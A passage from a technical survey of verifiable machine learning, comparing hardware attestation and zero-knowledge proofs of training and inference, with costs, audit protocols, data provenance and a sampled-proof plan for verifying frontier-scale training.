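Duddu and colleagues tested six small models on a protected Intel processor, without a graphics processor. Attestation, which involved hashing the inputs and outputs and signing the result, added at most 0.32% to the training time. That maximum was for the smallest model, which trained in 11 seconds. The longest run took about 59 hours, and attestation added 0.12 seconds.

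Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their tests on an Nvidia H100. Training GPT-2 took about 6.7 hours, and attestation added roughly three seconds when the whole dataset fitted into protected memory. When the program fetched records from disk, computing the multiplied hashes added 24 minutes. Hashing took a couple of minutes when they fine-tuned language models of 4 to 8 billion weights with LoRA, because there were about 52,000 records instead of 572,000. Each record takes about 2.4 milliseconds to hash whatever the task, so hashing adds proportionally more time to simple tasks. Computing statistics about a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, although the owner of a dataset would need to do this only once.

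These percentages don't include the slowdown from the protected environment, because both teams compared their systems with training on an already protected machine. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured that slowdown on eight Nvidia B200 processors by running the same jobs with protection on and off. A training step on a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it. The calculations were no slower, and the extra time went on encrypting the data that the processors sent each other.

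*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger slowdown in an earlier test. Each graphics processor held a full copy of the model and processed a different part of the batch. After every batch, the processors combined their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. The sender encrypted each piece and the receiver decrypted it, and the number of these transfers grew with the number of processors. With four processors, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

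| Test | What ran | Added training time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Networks of up to 15 million weights, no graphics processor | At most 0.32% | Protected machine |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Fine-tuning of BERT, a small language model, no attestation of graphics processors | Under 8% | Not stated |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | GPT-2 training, one H100 | 0.014% to 5.61% | Protected machine |
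| Chantasantitam and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning, 4 to 8 billion weights, one H100 | 0.10% to 2.27% | Protected machine |
| Asad and Grunseid | Models of 41 to 43 billion weights, eight B200s | 11% to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Unprotected machine |
| Lee and colleagues | Various models, four graphics processors | 768% on average before tuning | Unprotected machine |

The last two tests used different models and divided the work differently, so newer hardware may explain only part of the gap. For a model that fits on one machine with eight recent processors, protection and attestation together probably add less than 20% overhead.

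None of these researchers measured training across many machines, which the largest models require. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between graphics processors in different machines, so the data must pass through the main processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

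### Attested training on data from phones

Google already uses attestation to train the language models behind its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which the phone is the verifier and checks the program before sending any data.

A policy in a public log specifies the training program. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the log contains this policy and the software of the key service, which runs on protected hardware. The phone then encrypts its data and ties it to the policy. The key service gives the decryption key only to the program named in that policy, so Google's operators never see the typing data. Outsiders can read the program and confirm that it adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

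Under the previous system, phones computed the gradients themselves, and many were offline or interrupted when their turn came. That system trained a Japanese model on data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It trained an English model in three weeks instead of two months. The model's privacy budget (a measure of how much it could reveal about one person) was a third the size of its predecessor's, and people typed just as well with the new model. So far the models have had at most 10 million weights, and the system doesn't use graphics processors.

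The system also restricts repeated runs. An attestation signature shows that a run took place, but not that it was the only one, so a trainer could repeat an approved run with new random choices and publish only the result it liked. Google's concern is privacy, since someone who saw several noisy versions of the same result could average out the noise. The key service therefore records each run's progress. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart only from a state saved at the end of round 200 or later. Similar records could stop a lender from trying one seed after another.

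All this produces one shared model, so it doesn't show how each phone adapted its own copy. The phone's own chip would have to attest that. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention earlier work in which small Arm processors sign evidence that they used the right data and computed a model update correctly. They also describe *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024), whose protected environments sign evidence about the data entering and leaving each step of shared training. These environments are designed to guarantee that the computation is correct, not to keep it secret.

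### Hardware trust and cryptographic trust

Training with hardware attestation is much faster than proving it cryptographically. Duddu and colleagues ran attested training on a version of VGG-11 with 9 million weights, close to the network in Kaizen's main test. Ten passes through 11,852 images took 5.2 hours. At Kaizen's rate of 882 seconds for 16 images, a cryptographic proof of the same run would take about 76 days. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3.8 billion weights on about 52,000 examples in under three hours. At the 122 seconds per text that *VeriLoRA* needed for a slightly smaller model, proving every step would take 73 days. Both comparisons are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

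Attestation also covers the actual training computation, which can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and any optimiser or activation function. The signed hash is of the model that the lender will use, not of a whole-number copy that might behave differently. The verifier doesn't need to reproduce the result, so rounding differences between processors don't matter. Checking an attestation takes the same small amount of work for a model of any size.

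Trusted hardware can also keep more of the model secret. Most cryptographic proofs of training reveal the architecture and settings, but an attestation needs to contain only their hashes. The verifier then has to rely on someone else, or on the approved program, to check that the hidden settings were acceptable.

An attestation is sound only while the signing key stays inside the chip. A trainer who extracted the key could sign the hashes of any dataset and any model, including a model it had never trained, and the regulator's checks would all succeed. The regulator must also trust the manufacturer not to issue false certificates, and trust the firmware and operating system underneath the training program. A cryptographic proof, by contrast, is sound even if the trainer controls every machine involved, because forging it would mean solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve.

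Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated tool for finding flaws in security protocols, to confirm that their protocol meets its goals, assuming the hardware works as described. The approved program could still contain a mistake. Duddu and colleagues give the example of training with added noise, where an attestation confirms that the program ran but not that it implemented its privacy method correctly. A cryptographic proof that a faulty program ran would have the same problem.

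Even so, people already rely on such hardware where money is at stake. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, trusted computing helps build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network.

### Attacks and countermeasures

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken protections of this kind. The industry usually replies that the chips are not meant to withstand every such attack. Spoczynski and colleagues, of Intel Labs, exclude physical attacks from their threat model, along with side channels (clues such as timing that can reveal a secret). They expect other security measures to deal with both. According to Lee and colleagues, Nvidia's design is meant to withstand someone tapping the connections between chips, but its threat model also excludes side channels.

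That reply is more convincing when a customer rents protected machines from a large cloud company than when a lender trains on its own premises. The customer mainly fears a dishonest employee or another tenant, who may never get near the hardware. The lender has unlimited time alone with the chip and a reason to attack it. The danger, as Duddu and colleagues point out, is a leak of the signing key. A leak of the data would not matter, because the lender already owns it. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the training to take place in a data centre that the lender doesn't control.

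Programmers can also limit leaks by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on secret values, and chip designers can stop programs from sharing the fast memory that often leaks information. In confidential mode, Nvidia's processors restrict precise timers and switch off the tools developers use to study a program's performance. Google's policies can require a minimum firmware version, which shuts out machines without the latest security fixes. Its decryption keys also expire, which limits how long an attacker can use them.

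### Would rival states trust the same chip?

For an agreement between governments, dependence on the manufacturer may be a bigger obstacle than physical attacks. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' protocol, the verifier gets the correct measurements from Intel and Nvidia, and the prototype uses Nvidia's own online service to check the graphics processor's report. Both companies are American, so a Chinese inspector would have to believe that neither had built in a way to forge attestations, perhaps at the US government's request.

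Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make this objection to proprietary verification hardware such as protected AI chips, arguing that trust between states "cannot rest on any single firm's supply chain". Their own plan still accepts attested network cards as an interim measure. They also estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install throughout the data centres.

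Supporters of open hardware would publish the chip's design so that every party could examine it. The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees mentioned at the beginning take this approach. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that an open design would remove the dependence on one vendor, but expect this approach to take even longer because the states would first have to agree on the design. The states would also need a way to confirm that the factory had built the published design, such as examining randomly chosen chips.

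Shavit's plan to use isolated computers that both governments trust would need fewer special machines. The ordinary training chips would need no attestation, and the governments would have to inspect only the computers that re-run selected parts of the training.

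## What does a valid proof leave open about the data and the model in use?

A chip's signature or a cryptographic proof shows the regulator only that the model came from the files the lender supplied. Garg and colleagues assume in their formal definition that the trainer committed to the data honestly. The proof is still valid if the lender invents 10,000 borrowers, or changes "repaid" to "defaulted" in real records, and then follows the training algorithm exactly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name manipulated data as one of the two main limitations of their system.

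### Data signed by their source

One remedy is to have a third party vouch for the data. Suppose a credit bureau signs every repayment history it sends to the lender. The lender can then prove in zero knowledge that each record in its committed dataset carries a valid signature from the bureau. The regulator then knows the lender did not make up the records, even though she never sees them.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each person could sign their record with their own key. The trainer would then prove that every record has a valid signature from a different person. The paper leaves an efficient design, and a proof that it is secure, to future work.

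A signature shows who vouched for a record, but the record may still be wrong. Signing each record separately also does not stop the lender from leaving some out. If the bureau signed 30,000 histories, the lender could drop 2,000 and still prove that the bureau signed the other 28,000. The bureau could prevent this by signing the dataset as a whole.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses signatures on whole datasets. In its main example, a hospital arranges its patient records in a tree of hashes and signs the root together with a description such as "cancer, female, age 65+". A company then fine-tunes a language model on the records. A doctor who asks the model a question receives an answer with a proof that links the answer to the signed description.

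To keep this fast, ZKPROV does not prove the training steps. The company commits to the change in the weights, ΔW, and computes a list of random-looking numbers, v, from the secret values in its other commitments. It then multiplies each change by the matching number and adds up the results:

B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩

The company proves that the hospital's signature is valid, that B is correct, and that ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model. A hash links the doctor's question and the answer with the commitment to the description.

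If fine-tuning changed two weights by 3 and 2, and v is (4, 7), then B is 26, and the company can prove it. But if the company had trained on other records and changed the weights by 1 and 6, B would be 46, and it could prove that just as easily. The patient records enter these equations only through the signed root. The statements proved don't establish that the signed data influenced the model, although Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies this. The proof also doesn't show that the model gave the answer. They suggest adding Kaizen to prove the training and another system to prove the answers, which would close both gaps but bring back the computation that ZKPROV was meant to avoid.

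The performance figures are also hard to interpret. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 800 biomedical questions. They report proving times on a laptop of 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, but their comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. In a separate test, they report exactly the same times for one, two and three datasets as for 8, 16 and 32 layers. The dataset test used 800,000 weights per dataset, a ten-thousandth of the full model, so the proving time for all the weights remains unclear.

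### Finding a bank's records in someone else's data

If a bank loses customer records in a breach and later suspects that a fintech company trained a credit model on them, an ordinary proof of training will not show whether the committed data overlap with the bank's. The bank could show its records to an auditor, but doing so might break data-protection law.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, proposes a way to compare the two datasets without showing the auditor either one. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before training begins, so it cannot add the company's records to its own set afterwards. The company publishes a commitment to each training record and proves every training step. The auditor then uses each of the company's record commitments as a key and checks whether the bank's set contains it.

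The check relies on a zero-knowledge set, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. It lets a prover show whether a key is in a hidden set without revealing the other entries. The set is a tree with 128 levels of forks. Each bit of a key selects a branch, 0 for left and 1 for right, so every possible key has its own leaf. The bank fills in the leaves for its own records and commits to each fork above them, up to the root.

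A full tree would have 2^128 leaves, more than any computer could fill. The bank therefore leaves each empty branch unbuilt and places a commitment at its top, with a trapdoor that lets the bank choose the contents later. If a key leads into an empty branch, the bank fills in just that path and opens the leaf as "absent". The commitments above real records have no trapdoor, so the bank can't deny a record it has committed to. To prove that a record is present, the bank must show that no commitment on the path has a trapdoor, so it can't invent a match either.

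In tests on credit-card customers, the check found every record that came from the bank and produced no false matches. Each lookup adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, so looking up 30,000 records would add 600 megabytes and a little over two minutes. The training proof takes about 3 seconds per step, and the auditor needs about half a second to check it.

The protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, and it makes the final weights public. More seriously, the company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the lookups, and nothing proves that the two commitments contain the same numbers. Without such a proof, the lookups provide little evidence of what data a dishonest company trained on. Sharma calls fixing this the highest priority for future work. It looks solvable, since Garg and colleagues already prove that their row and column layouts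 match.

Because the keys are exact, a record with one altered digit gives a different key, and the lookup would miss it. The bank and the company must also get the same key from the same record, which seems to rule out a secret salt. Without one, someone who guessed a customer's entire record might be able to check it against the published keys.

### Audits of the committed data and model

A trainer that has committed to its data can answer other people's questions about that data. In ZkAudit, the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the trainer first proves the training and then runs audit functions that users send. A novelist could send a function that searches the data for her chapters. A user of a social network could ask whether its recommender system secretly hides certain posts. The trainer commits to its data before it sees these functions, so it can't remove the novelist's chapters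 in response.

Auditing a small recommender system can cost as little as $10, but the cost depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Reducing the scale from 2^15 to 2^12 cut the proving time for one MobileNet training step from 328 seconds to 47.5. Lower precision can make the model less accurate, because rounding distorts the small updates.

An audit answers only the question the user sent. A search for the novelist's sentences would miss a translation of them, as well as any copies outside the committed data.

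### Certifying that training protected privacy

Differential privacy is a promise about the training procedure. Take two datasets, x and y, that differ in a single record, and a training algorithm, M, that makes random choices. The algorithm is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[ M(x) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(y) ∈ S ] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the finished model reveals little about whether any one record was in the data. Trainers usually achieve this by limiting each record's effect on the gradient and adding random noise to every update.

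Nobody can tell from one set of finished weights how much noise was added during training. An auditor could attack the model to see what leaks out, but this gives only a lower bound on the leakage. To get a good estimate, she would also need to see intermediate updates and run many attacks. A proof of the training procedure can establish the amount of noise.

In *Confidential-DPproof*, Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues designed a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose that covers both the noise and the random choice of records. In the 100-hour run mentioned earlier, they trained an image classifier to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^0.55 is about 1.73, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 73% of its original value, plus 0.00001.

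Simpler models take much less computation to certify. Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine-Learning*, proved the training of a differentially private linear regression on 50,000 records in under six minutes, and the proof takes 0.17 seconds to verify. Linear regression has a direct formula based on a few totals over the data, so a trainer can avoid thousands of noisy gradient steps.

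Even this certificate depends on the data, because its guarantee applies to single records. It fully protects a person only if the dataset has one record for each person. Luck and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to check when the trainer alone supplies the data. With signatures from individuals, the trainer could prove that each record belongs to a different person.

### Why an audit needs fresh data

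Luck and colleagues show that an honestly trained and correctly certified model can still fail on new data. A certificate of accuracy usually covers one set of test records, but a regulator cares about accuracy on future applicants. They therefore define security over the whole population the model will serve.

No auditor can test everyone, so the definition needs three thresholds. Let t be the highest error rate that the regulator will accept, and δ a margin for chance. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.) Suppose t is 5% and δ is 2%:

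| | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator wants | Error in the population is at most t | 5% |
| What the audit checks | Error on the sample is at most t + δ | 7% |
| What a pass guarantees | Error in the population is at most t + 2δ | 9% |

A secure protocol must then meet four conditions. The first is completeness, which means that a trainer whose model has a true error of 5% or less should almost always pass. The next two, binding and zero knowledge, have their usual meanings. The fourth is new, a relaxed form of soundness under which the audit will almost certainly reject a committed model with a true error above 9%, whatever the trainer does. A model with a true error between 5% and 9% may pass or fail.

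The protocol that meets these conditions is short:

1. The trainer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws n records at random from the population and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on those records.

*zkLLMPoT* uses the same order for language models. For an accuracy audit, the chance of a wrong decision in either direction is at most

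2 · e^(−2nδ²)

apart from the negligible chance that the cryptography fails. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.02, the bound is 2 · e^(−8), or about 0.0007. Halving δ to 0.01 would take 40,000 records to reach the same confidence, and the trainer would have to prove four times as many predictions.

This formula holds only if the sample is independent of the model. Suppose the committed model is wrong about 10% of the population. On 10,000 fresh records it should make about 1,000 errors, and chance typically shifts that number by about 30. To pass, the model would have to make no more than 700 errors. That is at least 300 fewer than expected, or ten times the typical shift, which is practically impossible. But if the trainer knew the records while choosing the model or its training data, the sample would not be independent of the model, and a low error rate on those records would be weak evidence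 about anyone else. A proof of training would not restore the guarantee, because the trainer also chooses the training data.

The security argument must also account for a trainer that uses different models for different samples. Luck and colleagues imagine rewinding the trainer to the moment after the commitment and sending it a new sample. If the trainer passes with a different model, it has opened one commitment in two ways, which binding rules out. If the same model passes on sample after sample, its true error rate must be low.

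Public benchmarks are therefore unsuitable for such audits. A private test set also loses its value once a trainer has seen it, so the auditor has to keep collecting new records. For a credit model, that could mean finding 10,000 recent loans with known outcomes for every audit, which is expensive. The guarantee also covers only the population she sampled, so a model she certified in a boom might do much worse in a recession.

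Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification systems and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Many of the papers do not specify when the trainer sees the audit data. The repair can be simple. For example, one of the nine, a proof of accuracy for decision trees, fits into the third step of the protocol without changes.

The protocol also works for other properties that an auditor can measure on a sample, such as demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If the model approves 60% of one group and 52% of the other, the difference is 8 percentage points, and the regulator can set a limit on it as she would for the error rate. Differential privacy is harder to include because testing for it takes a lot of computing.

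### Proving that data were not used

Proofs of training support claims such as "we trained this model on licensed books". Rightsholders and people who want their data deleted usually need proof that the trainer did not use certain records, which is much harder to provide.

The hand-worked update showed that two different records can give a weight exactly the same value, so a trainer who used one could give a valid proof for the other. But two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to produce identical weights throughout a model with millions of them. A complete proof of training from random initial weights is therefore fairly good evidence that the trainer used the committed data, because every weight follows from that data, the settings and the random choices.

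Even then, the disputed records could have influenced the training. The trainer might have used them to choose the settings, or the committed dataset might contain text generated by another model trained on them. The dataset could also contain the records in a slightly different form, which an exact search would not find.

Most large models do not start from random weights. In ZkAudit, training may begin with a public pre-trained model, and the commitment does not cover that model's training data. If the novelist's search finds nothing, she knows that her chapters are absent from the data for the later training, but the base model may have been trained on them years earlier.

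Suppose a borrower asks the lender to remove her record and its influence on the credit model. The lender could commit to a new dataset, prove that her record is not in it, retrain from random weights and prove the training. She would then have good evidence about the new model but none about the old one, which the lender could still keep on another disk. A proof about one committed model can't show that no other copy exists. ZK-APEX has the same problem on phones.

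A deletion claim is therefore more precise if it includes the model's commitment string, as in "we trained the model with this commitment without using your record." The claim matters to the borrower only if the lender uses that model to score her next application.

### Tying answers to the certified model

A lender could certify one model and score applicants with another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a form of this called fairwashing, in which a provider shows the auditor an unbiased model and uses a biased one for its customers.

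The remedy is a proof of inference. For an applicant with features x and a score y, the lender proves that it knows a model M for which

C_M = Com(M; r),  y = M(x)

where C_M is the commitment in the certificate. Luck and colleagues note that the auditor may sign C_M, which would let applicants see that they have the right string. The same problem arises with language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for the one the user asked for.

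A proof of inference covers one run of the model, so it takes much less computation than a proof of training, but the provider needs a separate proof for every answer it wants to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average proving time of 526 seconds on 32 processor threads for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens. According to Anchuri and colleagues, an earlier system called zkLLM takes around 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights.

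Anthropic's FlashProve, published in November 2026, is far faster. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. At that speed, a text of 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a server with eight H100s needs to read the same text. A provider could do this for a disputed medical answer, but probably not for every message.

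FlashProve works on a whole-number copy of the model, as most of these systems do. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a commitment to such a copy can't certify that the copy behaves like the original. In its tests, the copy agreed with the original only after the researchers kept more digits in one central part of the calculation. A model from a cryptographic proof of training avoids this problem in principle because it consists of whole numbers from the start, so the lender could use the same weights for the training proof, the audit and the answers.

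Song describes another consequence of using a copy. If the copy and the served model disagree about an answer, an honest provider can't prove that answer. Each failure reveals a little about the hidden calculation, and this information accumulates over many questions.

Several systems from 2026 save work by checking only part of each calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider commits to the numbers that pass between layers and then proves a random selection of the layers. Song's system serves answers from the ordinary floating-point model at normal speed, later proves randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, and accepts small rounding differences.

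Song's default settings are meant to catch a provider who uses a cheaper model for a whole answer. They guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is wrong. Each random check then misses the cheating with a probability of at most one half, so the probability that 105 checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2^105. A provider who made 2^64 attempts would still have only about a 1 in 2^41 chance of success. The system runs 105 checks of each of three kinds, or 315 in all. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 checks in total and about 6.6 times as much proving. The method is still slow. With 153 checks, proving an answer from a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song has not yet completed the formal argument that this version is zero-knowledge.

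Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time to milliseconds. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and the client checks one random path back from the model's output to its input. For example, if a unit in the last layer has the value 11, and the two units that feed it have the values 4 and 3 and the weights 2 and 1, the client checks that 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11. The client then picks one of those two units at random and checks it the same way. In experiments, this reliably exposed a provider who used a substantially different model. It gives weaker protection against a provider who forges the intermediate values, although all the forgeries the researchers tried failed.

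| System | Model tested | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | Yes |
| Song | 600 million weights | 450 s, with 153 random checks | Intended, but the argument is incomplete |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Milliseconds | No |

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller relative overhead, with commitments adding 0.97% to the time LLaMA2 takes to answer. The paper measures security by how well the method resists particular attacks, which gives less assurance than a proof that covers every possible way of cheating.

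The methods that require the least computation may not suit a private model. In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the client sees some of the weights and intermediate values. *Sable* (2026), another proof system for language models, has the same drawback. According to the paper, a provider who used it for a closed model would end up publishing the model.

A provider can also refuse to prove an answer. *Sable* suggests that clients count the refusals, and a regulator could require a proof with every loan decision. The applicant would still have to check that the lender had entered her income and debts correctly. She would then know that the certified model had produced her score, but not whether the loan officer had followed it.

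## Could the training of the largest models be proved?

Full training has been proved only for neural networks with up to about 10 to 12 million weights. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights. Even if that time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step at Llama's size would take more than a year, and a training run has many thousands of steps. VeriLoRA has proved steps for a model with 13 billion weights, but only single steps that update small matrices added to the model.

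### The sceptical estimate

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They mention zero-knowledge proofs only briefly, because they estimate the proofs take 500,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved. They also object that existing proofs reveal the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

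The estimate starts from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Baker and colleagues count this run as one token. The same processor normally handles 668 tokens a second, so by that count, proving a token takes about 536,000 times as long as processing it without a proof (803 × 668).

However, Xia and colleagues report that the 803-second proof covers a text of 2,048 tokens. With that correction, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 260. This may be too low, because models process existing text faster than they generate new text, and the benchmark may have measured generation.

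The estimate is also for running a model, although later authors have quoted it as the overhead for training. Xia and colleagues report that proving LoRA steps on a model with 7 billion weights took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the steps themselves. The higher ratio implies an ordinary step of about 23 milliseconds, which seems too short for a model of that size, so the true ratio may be lower. VeriLoRA's own figures for a smaller model gave a ratio of 137. Even at that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost nearly $14 billion.

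### A plan to prove only a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that nobody can afford to prove every step of such a run. Their June 2026 proposal has the trainer record the run as it happens and later prove a random sample of the recorded calculations. It covers pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and works like this:

1. The trainer writes a specification of one training step, including the layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the way the machines exchange data. It hashes the specification together with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights, and publishes the result.
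2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, the processors hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes these hashes in a chain. A separate device hashes the traffic between the machines.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain. She then reveals a secret number that she committed to before training, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check.
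5. The trainer repeats those calculations and proves in zero knowledge that they follow the specification and match the published hashes. Where the values travelled between machines, they must also match the observed traffic.

If the trainer knew the secret number during the run, it could calculate the chosen steps honestly and cheat in all the others.

The auditor sees only a hash of the specification, so the architecture stays mostly private. She can still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

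### Why someone else has to watch the network

Because the trainer produces every hash in the chain, it could invent a consistent record of a modest training run while training something else on its machines.

A model of this size is trained on many machines, which must exchange messages at every step. If the software settings are fixed, the inputs to a step determine these messages exactly. The trainer can reconstruct them for the proof, and the auditor can compare their hashes with those from the separate device. The number of exchanges also shows how many steps the machines ran.

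In the stronger version, the auditor installs a passive tap on the cables. The weaker version uses network cards that attest to their own software. These are easier to install, but the auditor must trust their manufacturer. In both versions, the trainer must also trust the device, because the traffic can include weights and gradients. In the formal analysis, the device mixes a secret key into its hashes so that the auditor can't test guesses about the traffic. The analysis does not cover a trainer that colludes with the device or compromises it.

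Suitable devices don't exist yet. A fast 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, while a current Nvidia network card can hash about 10 gigabytes a second. The bytes on the cable also can't be matched to the numbers in the model by a stable rule, because Nvidia's communication software divides the data differently depending on its settings, and many messages contain partial sums. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to a model's numbers as they pass through the network.

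Network taps would be useful even without zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an alternative design that also combines taps with random samples from committed records. The main plan is to check the samples on isolated computers, much as Shavit suggested, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" if they mature.

### Why the run must be exactly repeatable

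The trainer can't store every intermediate result, so it has to recompute the ones that the auditor selects. If a recomputed number differs even in its last digit, its hash changes completely and an honest trainer fails the check. Some re-running methods tolerate small differences, but that doesn't help here because the hashes must match exactly.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much making training repeatable slowed it down for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 processors. The time per step rose by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of the extra time went on the backward pass through attention.

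Larger models are harder to repeat exactly because developers often split each matrix among the processors in a machine. The processors then have to exchange and add up their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that, for large messages, the repeatable settings they tested cut the speed of this exchange by 64% to 89%. They propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown. Exact repeatability seems achievable at large scale on suitable hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which used Google's own chips.

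Hardware faults could also make an honest trainer fail an audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a run of this size to use about 10 million processor-hours and suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without warning. An audit of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would then hit between one and ten affected steps on average. Baker and colleagues are less worried, citing studies that found at most 30 errors per billion device-hours, which would mean less than one in the whole run, but those studies counted only memory errors. If the higher estimate is right, the auditor needs a way to tell faults from cheating, and a cheating trainer could try to make its changes look like faults.

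Repeating a step also requires the weights from just before it. One copy of 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. The proposal keeps the last 100 copies, which take up 81 terabytes. At the assumed speed of about one step a second, those copies cover less than two minutes of training. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes.

An auditor who chooses steps at the end therefore depends on the trainer to rebuild old weights from occasional checkpoints, including the optimiser state and every random choice. Alternatively, she could commit to a separate secret number for each short window of training and check that window before the trainer deletes the data. If the trainer can't produce a selected value, she has to count this as a failure, because otherwise a cheat could avoid detection by discarding the evidence.

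### Proving the processor's own arithmetic

Most systems described so far prove a whole-number version of the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point calculation that the processor performed. They would use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a general system for proving that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs, and add special circuits for floating-point operations.

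A floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. In the 16-bit format that they assume for the weights, 3 is 192 × 2⁻⁶ and 5 is 160 × 2⁻⁵. To prove that their product is 15, the circuit checks that

192 × 160 = 30,720  and  −6 + (−5) = −11

because 30,720 × 2⁻¹¹ is 15. It then checks that the processor rounded correctly when it added the product to a running total. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations in the proof, compared with a single equation for a plain multiplication in a finite field.

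The random-list check for matrix products doesn't work here because it calculates the same result in two different orders, and rounding makes the answers differ even when the trainer is honest. Instead, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries from each large product, and the proof recomputes only those. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. Entries in the attention output take more work to check, so the cost estimate assumes only 500 of them, which raises the chance of missing the same share of errors to about 0.7%.

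Sampling entries makes the proof of a step roughly 100,000 times smaller, by the proposal's estimate. A form of sumcheck that tolerates rounding might reduce the main overhead by another factor of ten to a hundred, but nobody has yet adapted one to this task.

Nobody has proved a full backward pass in a processor's own number format either, even for a language model with a million weights. Kaizen proved the backward pass for a model with ten million weights, but in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving it in the processor's own format the riskiest milestone in their plan, and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

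### What it might cost

These are the estimates for a $100 million run at the scale of Llama 3.1:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight processors |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | Target for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Storing 100 copies of the weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated |
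| Proofs | 0.33% | Calculated for about 10,600 checks, most of them of a single operation |
| Total | About 2% to 10% | No one has built the complete system |

Proving a full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps in full would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The plan therefore includes only ten full-step proofs.

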